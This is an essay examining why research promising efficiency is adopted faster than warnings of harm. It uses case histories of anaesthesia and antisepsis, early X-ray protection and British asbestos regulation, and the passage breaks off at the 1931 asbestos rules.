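# Why efficiency findings are adopted quickly and warnings of harm slowly

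## What the pattern is and how delays are measured

Hospitals, factories and governments adopt some research findings within months and leave others unused for decades. People often observe that findings promising profit or efficiency spread quickly, while findings that warn of harm or call for less of something spread slowly. The European Environment Agency wrote in the 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* that since 2001 the world had become faster at adopting technology and slower to take policy action on complex, interlinked problems.

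Testing the observation requires narrower terms. An *efficiency finding* is a research result that lets people produce more, or produce more cheaply or quickly. A *limit* is a rule or practice meant to prevent harm by restricting how much or how fast people do something, or whether they do it at all.

### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that efficiency findings always spread faster than warnings of harm. A single warning that was acted on quickly enough can refute it. On 7 September 1854, the London physician John Snow recommended disabling a water pump in Broad Street that he blamed for a cholera outbreak, and the authorities removed its handle the next day. Few inventions have spread that quickly. Changing "always" to "usually" makes the claim harder to refute but also harder to test, because testing it requires counting cases.

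The weak form is that efficiency findings are adopted faster than limits when the adopter gets the gain and other people bear the harm. A factory owner who buys a faster machine keeps the extra output, but if its fumes make the neighbours ill, the illness doesn't appear in the factory's accounts. Unlike the strong form, the weak form predicts that limits will be adopted quickly when the person who would have to stop is also the one who would be hurt.

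In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, David Gee cites a review of the Agency's case histories by Le Menestrel and Rode, which found that in virtually every case the industry thought it profitable to carry on with the potentially harmful product. Gee adds that companies paid for little of the damage, because most of it fell on society at large. This is some evidence that profit slows the response to warnings, but it is not decisive. Nearly every product on sale is profitable to somebody, including those that regulators restricted promptly, so profit alone cannot distinguish the slow cases from the quick ones.

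A rival explanation is that the benefits of prevention come later than its costs. The preface to the first volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), describes the costs of prevention as tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, and the costs of inaction as vaguer, more scattered and later. This description combines the question of who pays with the question of when. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, addresses timing separately. A *preventive innovation* is a practice that people adopt now to avoid a possible later harm, and Rogers argues that such practices spread slowly partly because the reward is delayed. For example, a householder who buys flood insurance pays today and in most years gets nothing back. If flood insurance spreads slowly, the weak form cannot be the reason, because the same person pays and benefits.

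### A lag needs two dates

An *adoption lag* is the time from a useful finding to its wide use. A *warning lag* is the time from an early warning to an effective limit, where an *early warning* is the first credible published or official report that an activity may cause harm. The length of either lag depends on which start and end dates are used. A warning lag could plausibly start at the first suspicion or when the evidence became strong, and end with the first rule of any kind or the first rule that actually cut exposure, so one history can yield at least four different lags.

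The length of a delay depends on the date from which it is measured. In 1849, John Snow published a pamphlet arguing that contaminated water carried cholera. Officials removed the handle of London's Broad Street pump in 1854, five years after the pamphlet but only one day after he recommended it. Anyone who insisted on knowing the mechanism would have waited until 1884, when Robert Koch announced his discovery of the bacterium.

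A further interval often gets mixed in. *Latency* is the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm. It was a matter of hours for cholera and is decades for many industrial hazards, and while it runs there may be nothing to warn about. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, dated the steps separately for medicines that companies or regulators had taken off the market:

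| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of an adverse reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |

Critics of drug regulation could cite a delay of 18 years and defenders one of 6 for the same medicines, depending on which interval they measure. Only the interval from first report to first withdrawal measures how long a warning took to have an effect, and it ends when any one country withdraws the medicine. Of the medicines, 179 were withdrawn in a single country and only 43 worldwide, so for many patients withdrawal came later than the median suggests, or never. The shorter delays for newer drugs also need careful interpretation, because the last recorded withdrawals were in 2013, and a medicine launched in 1995 could not have shown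 a thirty-year delay by then.

Adoption lags are also measured inconsistently. People usually quote 17 years as the time medical research takes to reach practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers and found three estimates of 17 years that measured different things. One covered the time from original research to implementation and was calculated by adding up results from studies of single stages. Another came from tracing papers on the care of newborns back through four generations of citations. The third was the top of a range, from 10 to 17 years, between the discovery of a drug and its sale. Only one study in the review used implementation in practice as its end point. Morris and colleagues also note that some lag is necessary to establish that a treatment is safe and works.

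Both kinds of study are biased towards findings that were eventually acted on. Several of the adoption studies worked backwards from established practice to the original papers, which leaves out every useful finding that nobody took up. Onakpoya and colleagues counted withdrawn drugs, so their sample excludes every harmful drug still on sale. The delay across all findings is presumably longer than the studies measured.

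### The *Late lessons* reports

The European Environment Agency's two reports collect dated histories of warnings across many industries. Seven editors, chaired by the Danish environmental engineer Poul Harremoës, produced the 2001 volume, and outside specialists wrote its 14 case studies. The agency asked each specialist four questions. When did the first credible scientific warning of potential harm appear? What did regulators and others do or fail to do, and when? What costs and benefits followed, and for whom? What lessons can future decision-makers draw?

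The answers to the first two questions give the dates needed to measure a warning lag. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter in which the editors drew the cases together, reports that the gap lasted years or decades in many cases and more than a century in some. The question about costs and benefits was the hardest, partly because most authors were technical experts and not specialists in economic assessment.

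The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects were by then largely established scientifically, and authors who had been involved in the cases. Joe Farman, who wrote on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it, and Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had spent years in the US government trying to reduce workers' exposure to it. The Agency disclosed this and asked the authors to be objective. Still, a scientist who raised an alarm is not the ideal judge of when it became credible.

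The editor of the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) consulted an advisory board, members of the Agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy of occupational and environmental health. This time, authors used seven questions to structure their chapters, which other experts reviewed. The volume also covered newer technologies, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology, on which the science was far from settled.

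All 14 cases in the 2001 volume concern hazards that governments had once treated as harmless at prevailing levels of exposure. The editors also invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution. Their contacts pointed to an American publication with about 25 candidates, but nobody would submit even the strongest half dozen. The 2013 volume filled this gap with a chapter on 88 alleged false alarms, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Of the 34 case studies in the two volumes, Gee counts five as examples of precautionary action.

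Cases that editors pick because they went badly can show how people come to ignore a warning, but not how often this happens. Judging the frequency requires the total number of credible warnings, which the volumes do not give. Fourteen neglected warnings would be a scandal if there had been twenty credible warnings in all, but close to a good record if there had been two thousand.

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) called conclusions from convenient or prominent cases "an invitation to bias and error". To avoid this, they compiled 2,878 distinct risks from the published literature, drew 100 at random and scored how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each one in every year from 1970 to 2004. Averaged over the sample, neither side was significantly more precautionary, although the famous transatlantic disputes over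 beef hormones and genetically modified crops suggest otherwise. The scores compare the two jurisdictions with each other and do not measure the delay between a warning and regulation.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University selected warnings regardless of how they turned out. He took 31 public controversies over health and technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged, a generation later, that 18 of the warnings had been valid and 13 had not, according to a review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* in the magazine *Resources*. His sample is better for this purpose, but it leaves out warnings that drew too little attention to cause a public controversy.

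### What people knew, and who had to prove it

Whether people deserve blame for a delay depends on what anyone could have known. The Agency's editors distinguish three conditions that are all commonly called uncertainty. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Under *uncertainty* in the strict sense, they know the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. Under *ignorance*, some of the outcomes have not occurred to anyone. Before 1974, nobody had proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, so there was no warning to neglect and the warning lag had not begun.

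The editors distinguish between ignorance across a whole society and ignorance among decision-makers when somebody else had the knowledge. Most of their cases are of the second kind. In such cases, a warning lag can run for years without anyone acting in bad faith. The boundaries between the conditions are also matters of judgement. The European Environment Agency listed asbestos as a known risk from 1965 in its 2001 table, but from 1930 in the 2013 version.

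The *burden of proof* is the duty to show harm before a limit is set, or to show safety before use is allowed. Whichever side bears it loses while the evidence is incomplete. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law deliberately set unequal standards for the two duties. Regulators could restrict a substance on a "scientific suspicion of risk", which Gee puts at a probability of roughly 10 to 33 per cent, while a manufacturer defending a suspect substance had to show its safety beyond reasonable doubt, which he puts at 90 per cent or more.

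The Swedish rule applies the *precautionary principle*, the idea that reasonable grounds for concern can justify action before anyone has proved harm. German scientists and officials developed it as an explicit doctrine in the 1970s, while trying to work out why forests were dying. Agreements on the ozone layer and the North Sea included it between 1987 and 1990, and the Rio Declaration of 1992 extended it to the environment as a whole. Under the German version, preventing a hazard should not cost far more than the likely benefit. Critics often cite a ministerial declaration on the North Sea that called for action even with "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link", and they take it to permit action without any evidence. Gee replies that they have misread it, because the principle still requires evidence that makes a link plausible, which is much weaker than evidence that proves one.

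### Two errors and their price

A regulator with incomplete evidence can make two kinds of mistake. A *missed warning* leaves a real hazard in place. A *false alarm*, in the strict sense, is regulatory action on a suspected risk that later evidence showed, with high confidence, not to exist. Scientific convention guards mainly against false alarms. Researchers usually report an effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, and a small study of a real hazard will often fail that test.

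Talbot Page argued in 1978 for balancing the social costs of the two errors. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report his finding that this works better than trying to avoid only one of them. An invented example shows how these costs determine how much evidence is needed.

Suppose that replacing a factory solvent costs 10 million euros, whether or not the solvent is harmful. If it is harmful and the factory keeps using it, the resulting illness costs 100 million. If the probability of harm is *p*, carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × 100 million, so replacement is cheaper once *p* passes 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, carrying on costs 20 million on average, compared with 10 million for replacement. Replacement is then the better policy, even though the warning will be a false alarm four times in five. If the illness cost only 12 million, *p* would have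 to exceed about 83 per cent for replacement to be cheaper.

In 1965, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill reached the same conclusion without doing the arithmetic. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence and replace an industrial oil on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the fats and sugar they like.

The example is simpler than most real decisions. Regulators can often choose a warning label or an exposure cap instead of a ban, and the National Academies note that hazards also usually vary in degree. Under strict uncertainty, nobody can give a defensible value for *p*. The harm from a false alarm may also exceed the cost of the new solvent because, as Mazur observes, a false alarm frightens people needlessly and takes away some of the credibility regulators will need for the next warning.

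The same numbers also illustrate the weak form of the claim. Suppose the factory's owners pay the full 10 million for replacement but only 15 million of the 100 million in harm, with the rest falling on workers, neighbours and public hospitals. Replacement then saves the owners money only when *p* exceeds 67 per cent. If their share of the harm is below 10 million, it never does, even when the harm is proved. At 20 per cent, a health inspector and an honest plant manager could agree on every figure in the same study, yet the inspector could favour replacement because of the total harm while the manager opposed it because of the cost to the owners.

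## Anaesthesia, antisepsis and X-rays: delay where no industry resisted

A factory owner's share of the costs can explain a slow response to a warning, but delays also occur where nobody profits from the hazard. Surgeons took up anaesthesia within months but needed decades to make the prevention of infection routine, though no nineteenth-century business profited from infected wounds. The first international limit on X-ray exposure came 38 years after the first injuries, even though many of the people injured were the experts best placed to demand protection. Neither delay involved manufactured doubt, an organised effort to make evidence of harm look weaker than it is.

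### Ether, chlorine and carbolic acid

On 16 October 1846, at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, the dentist William Morton gave an unnamed gas to a man having a tumour cut from his jaw. The patient only muttered during the operation. *Slow Ideas*, by the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande (2013), describes how quickly anaesthesia then spread. Morton had applied for a patent and refused to say what the gas was, but on 18 November the surgeon Henry Jacob Bigelow reported that it smelled of ether, which was enough for other surgeons to start using it. They were using ether in Paris and London by mid-December, in almost every European capital by February and in most regions of the world by June 1847. Within seven years, virtually every hospital in America and Britain had adopted anaesthesia.

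This lag is the shortest possible estimate because it is counted from the first public demonstration. Henry Bashford, in *The Foundations of Modern Surgery II*, finds it inexplicable that surgeons were not already using anaesthesia routinely by then.

In May 1847, while ether was still spreading, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis began a handwashing experiment at the General Hospital in Vienna. Doctors and medical students worked in the hospital's maternity Clinic 1 and midwives in its maternity Clinic 2, and far more women died of childbed fever, an infection after birth, in Clinic 1. That March, a colleague of Semmelweis had died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed much the same damage as the dead mothers' bodies. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying particles from corpses to women in labour, so he made the staff of Clinic 1 wash their hands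 in a chlorine solution.

Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the clinic's mortality from his records:

| Clinic 1 | Deaths among women admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846, no chlorine | 2,117 of 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847, no chlorine, few autopsies | 75 of 1,523 | 4.9% |
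| April 1847, no chlorine, autopsies resumed | 57 of 312 | 18.3% |
| June 1847 to February 1849, chlorine | 122 of 6,189 | 2.0% |

Chlorine washing was associated with one fewer death for about every eleven women, compared with the years before October 1846. Deaths had already dipped in the winter of 1846, before the washing began, which Semmelweis attributed to a change of staff. His replacement as assistant physician that winter rarely attended autopsies, and deaths rose again when Semmelweis returned. He performed autopsies regularly and had probably infected many of the women himself.

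Stang and colleagues also checked whether the clinic could have produced the fall in its death rate by sending dying women to other wards, as it had sometimes done before 1847. They consider this unrealistic, because hiding a death rate as high as that of 1846 would have meant transferring another 360 dying women in 1848, eight times the 45 deaths the clinic recorded.

Before Semmelweis, the doctors Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen in 1795 and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston in 1843 had suspected that birth attendants transmitted the disease. The delay in heeding the warning therefore began at least half a century before the experiment in Vienna.

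Louis Pasteur had shown that living organisms in the air cause putrefaction. In *Antiseptic Principle Of The Practice Of Surgery* (1867), Joseph Lister reasoned that a dressing that killed them would protect a wound. He used carbolic acid, which Carlisle had been using to treat its sewage. In 1870 he reported that 16 of 35 amputation patients had died in his Glasgow wards before he introduced the method and 6 of 40 afterwards, a fall from 46 to 15 per cent. According to Gawande, Lister's recommendations took a generation to become routine. Two decades after Lister's 1867 paper, a trainee at the Boston hospital where Morton had demonstrated ether saw surgeons give their hands only a cursory wash and operate in coats stiff with old blood.

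The quick adoption of anaesthesia, or at least of ether's successor chloroform, had meanwhile made the neglect of antisepsis more harmful. According to *The Greatest of the Victorians*, an early account of Lister's career, British hospitals saw more gangrene and blood poisoning in the 1860s than in the 1840s because anaesthesia had enabled surgeons to do more.

### Visible pain and invisible germs

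Gawande rejects three familiar explanations for the contrast. He argues that money favoured both innovations, since a lower death rate would also attract paying patients, and patients who survived were more likely to pay their bills. Both ideas sounded absurd to surgeons at first, and both were troublesome in practice. The ether inhaler needed constant tinkering, and an imprecise dose of chloroform could kill, but instead of giving up, surgeons created a new medical specialty to handle these difficulties.

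He finds two remaining differences. Pain was visible and immediate, while germs were invisible and did their damage well after the operation. Anaesthesia also improved surgeons' work, because they could operate calmly instead of rushing while the patient screamed and struggled. Lister's method made their work more unpleasant, because they had to operate in a spray of carbolic acid, which burned their hands even when dilute.

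Surgeons' burned hands fit the weak form of the claim, because antisepsis took up their time and damaged their skin while patients got most of the benefit. The burden and the benefit can fall on different people in this way even when no industry is involved.

Gawande's dismissal of money as an explanation is less convincing for Vienna. Its maternity clinics treated women free of charge and assigned them to a clinic by the day and hour they arrived, so a bad record cost the doctors no fees. Calling the harm "invisible" also needs qualifying. People noticed when one woman in nine died, and Viennese women were so afraid of Clinic 1 that they tried to time their admission to avoid it. But nobody could see the connection between a particular doctor's hands and a particular death.

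Disbelief in germs may account for some of the delay in the 1840s, but it cannot explain the omissions Gawande found in community hospitals in north India shortly before 2013. Only 4 per cent of birth attendants washed their hands for examinations and deliveries, and staff followed about ten of 29 recommended practices in an average birth. One experienced nurse had learned that a newborn stays warm best against its mother's skin, which costs nothing and cuts deaths among small or premature babies by a third. She still wrapped one baby separately because his mother said she felt cold. The baby looked fine to the nurse, and if he became ill it would probably happen at home. Half the hospital's posts were vacant, so overwork may explain some of the omissions.

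### Were the doubters unreasonable?

Semmelweis's critics had weaker evidence than the table above, though the usual story assumes that doctors ignored convincing evidence. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) points out that the first published report covered only the last seven months of 1847, when 3.04 per cent of the women died. Mortality was high in three of those months, partly because doctors had examined a woman with an infected tumour and then other patients without washing in between. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, compared the 3.04 per cent with 5.6 per cent for the first five months of the year and attributed the difference to natural variation.

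Even the 5.6 per cent was probably too low. A table gave 912 births for February 1847, about three times the number in neighbouring months, and Lynøe and colleagues think the true figure was 312. That would raise the death rate for those five months to 7.8 per cent. The much better results for 1848, when only 1.3 per cent of the women in Clinic 1 died, remained unpublished until Semmelweis's book of 1861. He wrote there that he had trusted time to clear a path for the truth, so he was partly responsible for more than a decade of the delay.

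His method also spread further than his reputation. Lynøe and colleagues conclude that many European clinics adopted chlorine washing while rejecting his theory, and that doctors in the British Isles were already using it because they thought the disease was contagious. In January 1852 a journal notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, called his evidence overwhelming. Vienna did worse than some places where doctors had only read about the discovery. Semmelweis's successors kept up the washing half-heartedly, and mortality in Clinic 1 rose back to 9.1 per cent in 1854.

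Lister's case has a similar weakness. Tröhler's *Statistics and the British controversy about the effects of Joseph Lister's system* compares Lister's figures with the death rates for the whole Glasgow infirmary. Across the infirmary, 9 per cent of patients died after arm amputations in 1865 and 60 per cent in 1867, because hospital infections came and went in epidemics. Lister's wards did between three and seven such amputations in each year for which he gave figures. He gave none for 1865, when the infirmary's death rate was low, and blamed imperfect records.

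The main weakness in Lister's evidence is that he compared his new patients with earlier ones, while hospitals were becoming cleaner and surgical technique was changing. In Glasgow, typhus was also declining and wages were rising, so patients may have become better able to resist infection. Chance is a smaller concern, because Lynøe and colleagues calculate that a difference as large as the one between 16 deaths in 35 patients and 6 in 40 would arise by luck only about five times in a thousand. Deaths after arm amputation fell slowly, to around 15 per cent by 1895.

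*The Lancet* repeatedly suggested that a teaching hospital set aside one ward for antiseptic treatment and compare the results, but none did. Lister preferred case histories and laboratory work to numbers, according to McGill University's *No time for statistics*, which draws on research by the historian Thomas Schlich. His opponent Lawson Tait, a surgeon who relied on cleanliness, published a series of 100 ovarian operations, done without any of Lister's precautions, in which only three patients died. Anyone who read both men's figures in the 1880s had reason to think that soap and water might work as well as carbolic acid.

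Surgeons also had trouble knowing what to adopt. Lister kept changing his dressings and solutions, and critics took every change as an admission that the previous version had failed. Worboys (2013), in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, rejects the charge that Lister's writing was confusing. He argues that the changes were improvements and that the long case histories taught surgeons how to carry them out. But he also holds that the critics had very good reasons for their objections, given what surgeons then knew, and that many surgeons adopted only parts of the method. The Boston surgeons who operated in filthy coats did soak their instruments in carbolic acid. Whether they count as adopters, and therefore how long the adoption lag was, depends on how adoption is defined.

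In some places the lag was much shorter than a generation. *The little-known history of cleanliness and the forgotten pioneers of handwashing* says Lister's antiseptic method spread swiftly, partly through the hundreds of medical students he taught. *Abstracts and Gleanings*, a contemporary report, says German surgeons unanimously favoured it, although its author had found the method unknown in leading Paris hospitals in 1875. When Lister addressed an international congress in Amsterdam in 1879, the audience stood and cheered. London was the well-known exception. *Lord Lister* (1918), a memoir by a doctor who trained there in the 1870s, recalls that in seven years at a large hospital he never heard antisepsis mentioned in a surgical lecture. An earlier instalment of *Lord Lister* adds that students who knew the method lost favour with their examiners.

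Gawande's two factors, that germs were invisible and that carbolic acid burned surgeons' hands, may explain why antisepsis spread more slowly than ether everywhere. But they cannot explain why one city took ten years longer than another, since both were as true in Halle as in London. Tröhler suggests that German and Swiss surgeons found it easier to accept ideas that came from laboratories. A cruder reason is that London examiners could punish a student for agreeing with Lister.

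### Why prevention spreads slowly

Everett Rogers, whose work on delayed rewards explained the slow sale of flood insurance, gave a more general account of why innovations spread. He listed five attributes that affect the speed of adoption. Legal Evolution's *Fast versus slow innovations* (2017), which applies the list to Gawande's examples, reports that for most innovations the five together explain between 49 and 87 per cent of the variation in adoption rates. Ether and antisepsis compare as follows:

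| Attribute | Ether | Antisepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage: how much better it seems than what it replaces | Pain stopped at once | Fewer deaths, days or weeks later |
| Compatibility: how well it fits existing habits and beliefs | Strange, but the operation itself stayed the same | New routines, justified by a disputed theory |
| Simplicity: how easy it is to understand and use | Poor | Poor |
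| Trialability: how easily people can test it on a small scale | One patient was enough | One patient showed little |
| Observability: how easily others can see the result | A silent patient before an audience | An infection that did not happen |

Lister's own figures show how much it matters whether surgeons can judge a method by trying it. The survival rate among his amputation patients rose from 54 per cent before antisepsis to 85 per cent afterwards. A sceptical surgeon who tried antisepsis on one patient would have learned very little if the patient lived, because the patient would have had a better than even chance under the old treatment too. If the patient died, as about one in seven did, the surgeon might have dropped a method that worked. A surgeon who tried ether, however, could see during the first operation whether it worked.

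Preventive innovations tend to do badly on several attributes. Their advantage is that a harm does not occur, and the person who avoided it usually cannot tell. Someone who installs a burglar alarm and is never burgled may have been protected by the alarm or just lucky. Only records of many cases can show the benefit, and in the 1860s few surgeons kept good records or trusted other people's.

The list has its own weakness, because anyone who already knows that ether succeeded can easily find reasons to score it highly and to treat its poor score on simplicity as unimportant. Scores that people assigned before an innovation spread would be better evidence. Still, unlike the weak form of the claim, the attributes imply that if harm comes late and is hard to see, prevention will be slow even when the person at risk makes the decision.

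### X-rays: the experts were the victims

Early radiology is a good test of that prediction. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895 and publicised them by sending colleagues a picture of the bones in his wife's hand. Researchers published over 1,000 papers on the rays in 1896. Anyone with a suitable tube could try them and show others the result on a plate.

The injuries appeared almost as quickly. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) lists them month by month. Within three months an experimenter had a bald patch after trying to detect a coin through someone's head, and a month later Thomas Edison complained of sore, red eyes. One man who exposed his abdomen for two hours a day developed pain and diarrhoea. His symptoms cleared up during a fortnight in the country, returned when he resumed his experiments and disappeared once he shielded himself with lead.

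Even after this, experts disagreed about the cause. Some blamed electric charges, others ultraviolet light, ozone or particles of platinum from the tube. Sylvanus Thompson, the first president of Britain's Röntgen Society, favoured electricity. Most accepted that the rays themselves were responsible only after experiments on rats in 1900. The argument lasted four years, which is short by the standards of industrial hazards, and the people arguing had burned hands, so they had strong reason to want the right answer.

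Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015) estimated how dangerous the work was in *Early X-ray workers*. Their main source was a German book of honour with biographies of 404 people who had died from working with radiation. The book gave them a count of victims, but to calculate the risk they also needed the number of people who took up the work, which nobody had recorded. They estimated it with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If 40 people later named in the book were working in a country in a given year, and 10 of them appear on a radiological society's list of 200 members, the list includes a quarter of the known group. If it also includes a quarter of all the other X-ray users, the country had 800 in total.

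Repeating this for successive years showed how fast the profession was growing. In Germany, about 220 people a year took up X-rays between 1905 and 1908, and on average 2.8 of each year's beginners eventually died from radiation, a risk of 1.3 per cent. The estimated risk was 2.1 per cent for people who started in the United States between 1900 and 1903. For those who started in 1896, it was 13 per cent in Germany and 24 per cent in the United States.

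Kemerink and colleagues call the 1896 figures somewhat speculative. The calculation assumes that roughly as many people began using X-rays in 1896 as in later years. If a craze drew in more, the true risk was lower. It also assumes that future victims were no more likely than their colleagues to join a society. If the keenest workers both joined and received the largest doses, the method underestimates the size of the profession and overestimates the risk. Any victims missing from the book would make the estimated risk too low. The calculation leaves out people who used X-rays casually or to remove hair in beauty parlours.

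Even allowing for wide margins of error, the risk to beginners seems to have fallen about tenfold in the first decade, before any country had a protection committee. Radiologists put screens around their tubes and stood further from the beam. By 1905 one prominent German practitioner was wearing protection that a colleague compared to a suit of armour. The weak form predicts this, because the people who had to change their habits were the people getting burned. In Germany, suppliers of X-ray apparatus were 2.8 times as likely as doctors to become victims, which may be one reason nobody in the trade campaigned to deny the danger.

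Formal protection took much longer. Barrie Lambert, in *Radiation*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, says the Boston dentist William Rollins wrote more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging doctors to use the smallest possible exposure. Doctors often ignored him. The German radiological society published the first set of protection rules in 1913. British radiologists recommended a code of practice in 1915, when the war was bringing in many poorly trained operators, but few people seem to have followed it. An American committee began work in 1920 and a British one in 1921, the year the death of the radiologist Ironside Bruce led newspapers to question the shielding of X-ray tubes. An international committee followed in 1928 and in 1934 set the first international numerical limit, which Doll gives as 1 rad a week.

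### Harm that took thirty years to appear

Burns taught radiologists to fear burns. Cancer was another matter, because its latency was longer than the whole history of the profession. In 1911 a German doctor named Hesse collected the cases known by then. Kemerink and colleagues did the same a century later for people who died of skin cancer:

| Average time from starting X-ray work | Hesse, 1911 | Kemerink and colleagues |
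|---|---|---|
| To chronic skin inflammation | 7.5 years | 8.5 years |
| To skin cancer (or, in the later study, the first lost finger) | 9 years | 19.5 years |
| To death | 9.5 years | 30.4 years |

Hesse could not have met a patient who died thirty years after first using X-rays, because in 1911 they were barely fifteen years old. His cases were necessarily those that had developed quickly. Most of these were severe, which made cancer look like a consequence of bad burns. An operator who had worked for ten years without such a burn therefore seemed safe. Several operators concluded that they were insensitive to the rays and learned otherwise after they had reduced their exposure, by which time stopping work did little good.

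Leukaemia was even harder to recognise, because it leaves no mark on the hand and also occurs in people who have never been near an X-ray tube. A French doctor reported five cases among radiologists in 1931. In 1934, the year of the first international exposure limit, two specialists reviewing the known injuries could not decide whether to include the disease. In 1944, a researcher named March made the first strong comparison by matching a membership list of American radiologists against published death notices. Leukaemia accounted for 4.57 per cent of radiologists' deaths and 0.44 per cent of other physicians' deaths, but the figure for radiologists was based on about eight cases.

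The 1934 limit therefore addressed the harm that people could see. Doll writes that until the end of the Second World War, most experts thought that avoiding visible damage to tissue would also avoid cancer. A meeting in Canada concluded only in 1949 that any dose might carry some risk.

### A limit needs a unit

Before 1928, radiologists who wanted a numerical limit on exposure had no agreed unit for it. Rollins instead put a photographic plate outside the tube's housing and considered the shielding adequate if the plate didn't fog within seven minutes. This tested the equipment but couldn't measure how much radiation a person received over a year. Radiologists routinely judged a tube's strength by holding a hand in the beam, a practice the German radiologist Heinrich Albers-Schönberg was still warning them against in 1903.

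In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a limit of one hundredth of the dose that reddens skin, spread over a month. Lambert converts this to very roughly 700 millisieverts a year, 35 times today's limit for workers. The proposal was an advance, but a unit based on reddened skin directs attention to skin and can't show whether a dose that causes no redness will cause a tumour three decades later.

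The international committee's first report, in 1928, gave advice on working practices but set no dose limit. *International Commission on Radiological Protection*, an encyclopaedia entry on the committee's successor, attributes the omission to the difficulty of defining a relevant measure of dose. Physicists adopted a unit of exposure, the roentgen, in the same year, and a numerical limit followed six years later. This sequence suggests that the lack of a suitable measure did delay the limit.

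Radiologists could keep their hands out of the beam and use lead screens without a unit for measuring radiation. The rules of 1913 and the committee recommendations of the early 1920s all came before the roentgen. The lack of a unit can therefore explain why there was no numerical exposure limit until 1934, but not why formal rules of any kind took seventeen years. The delay between exposure and illness is a better explanation, along with the usefulness of X-rays and the fact that careful radiologists had already dealt with the worst burns on their own.

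Patients waited longer for protection than radiologists did. Rollins had warned early in the century against X-raying pregnant women, but doctors went on doing it. In 1958 the epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked the practice to childhood leukaemia, and medical authorities at first rejected her finding too. Shops in the 1940s and 1950s X-rayed children's feet to fit their shoes. Britain introduced its first regulations specifically on radiation safety in 1961, and its first for medical exposures in 1988. Latency would have delayed protection for patients in any case, because a leukaemia that appears years after a single examination is harder to trace than a burn on the operator's hand. But the radiologist who decided whether to take an X-ray also no longer bore most of the risk.

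## Asbestos: how the dates chosen change the length of the delay

Early radiologists had a personal reason to be careful, because the rays burned their own hands. Asbestos factory owners had much less reason, because the dust mainly harmed the people who worked with it, and only after years or decades. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931 and banned asbestos in 1999. The warning lag was just under two years or just over a hundred, depending on which warning and which rule one chooses.

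### A cheap mineral that does not burn

Asbestos is the common name for a group of fibrous minerals. The fibres are very strong and resist fire and acid, yet workers can spin them into yarn and weave them into cloth, according to the historian Peter Bartrip's *Too little, too late?* (1998). Mining of chrysotile, or white asbestos, began at Thetford in Canada in 1879. Within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products, according to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume.

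Britain imported about 19,000 tons of asbestos a year for its own use in the 1920s, and in 1957 it imported more than seven times as much as in 1931. Imports into the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s and stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980. Demand was high partly because asbestos was cheap and partly because it prevented some kinds of harm. A writer in 1919 claimed that asbestos insulation could have saved 95 per cent of the 2,216 people who died in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s. Anyone who proposed a limit on asbestos had to weigh a slow lung disease against the more visible danger of fire.

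### A century of warnings

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, described the "evil effects" of asbestos dust in the inspectors' annual report for 1898. The government's medical inspector, Thomas Legge, had examined the dust under a microscope and found jagged particles like glass. A year later the London doctor Montague Murray saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man had worked in the carding room, where machines combed the fibre, and said he was the only one still alive of the ten people working there when he started.

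Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now taking more trouble over dust. The inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. That year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. British inspectors investigated again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to go further, although by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

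The medical evidence grew quickly after 1924, when the pathologist William Cooke published the case of Nellie Kershaw, who had died after working in the spinning room of Turner Brothers in Rochdale. In March 1928, after a Glasgow doctor reported another sick asbestos worker, the Factory Inspectorate asked one of its medical inspectors, Edward Merewether, to investigate. He examined 363 workers and found that about a quarter had asbestosis, scarring of the lungs. None of those employed for less than four years had it, but 66 per cent of those employed for 20 years or more did. The true rates were probably higher, because Merewether saw only people still well enough to work.

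Merewether's report, written with the engineering inspector Charles Price, came out in March 1930. Inspectors then worked with manufacturers on ventilation methods. The resulting regulations were dated 31 December 1931 and came into force on 1 March 1932. They covered the dustiest factory processes. Because Merewether had found little disease among spinners, the inspectors and manufacturers used the dust level in one type of spinning as the threshold for requiring controls.

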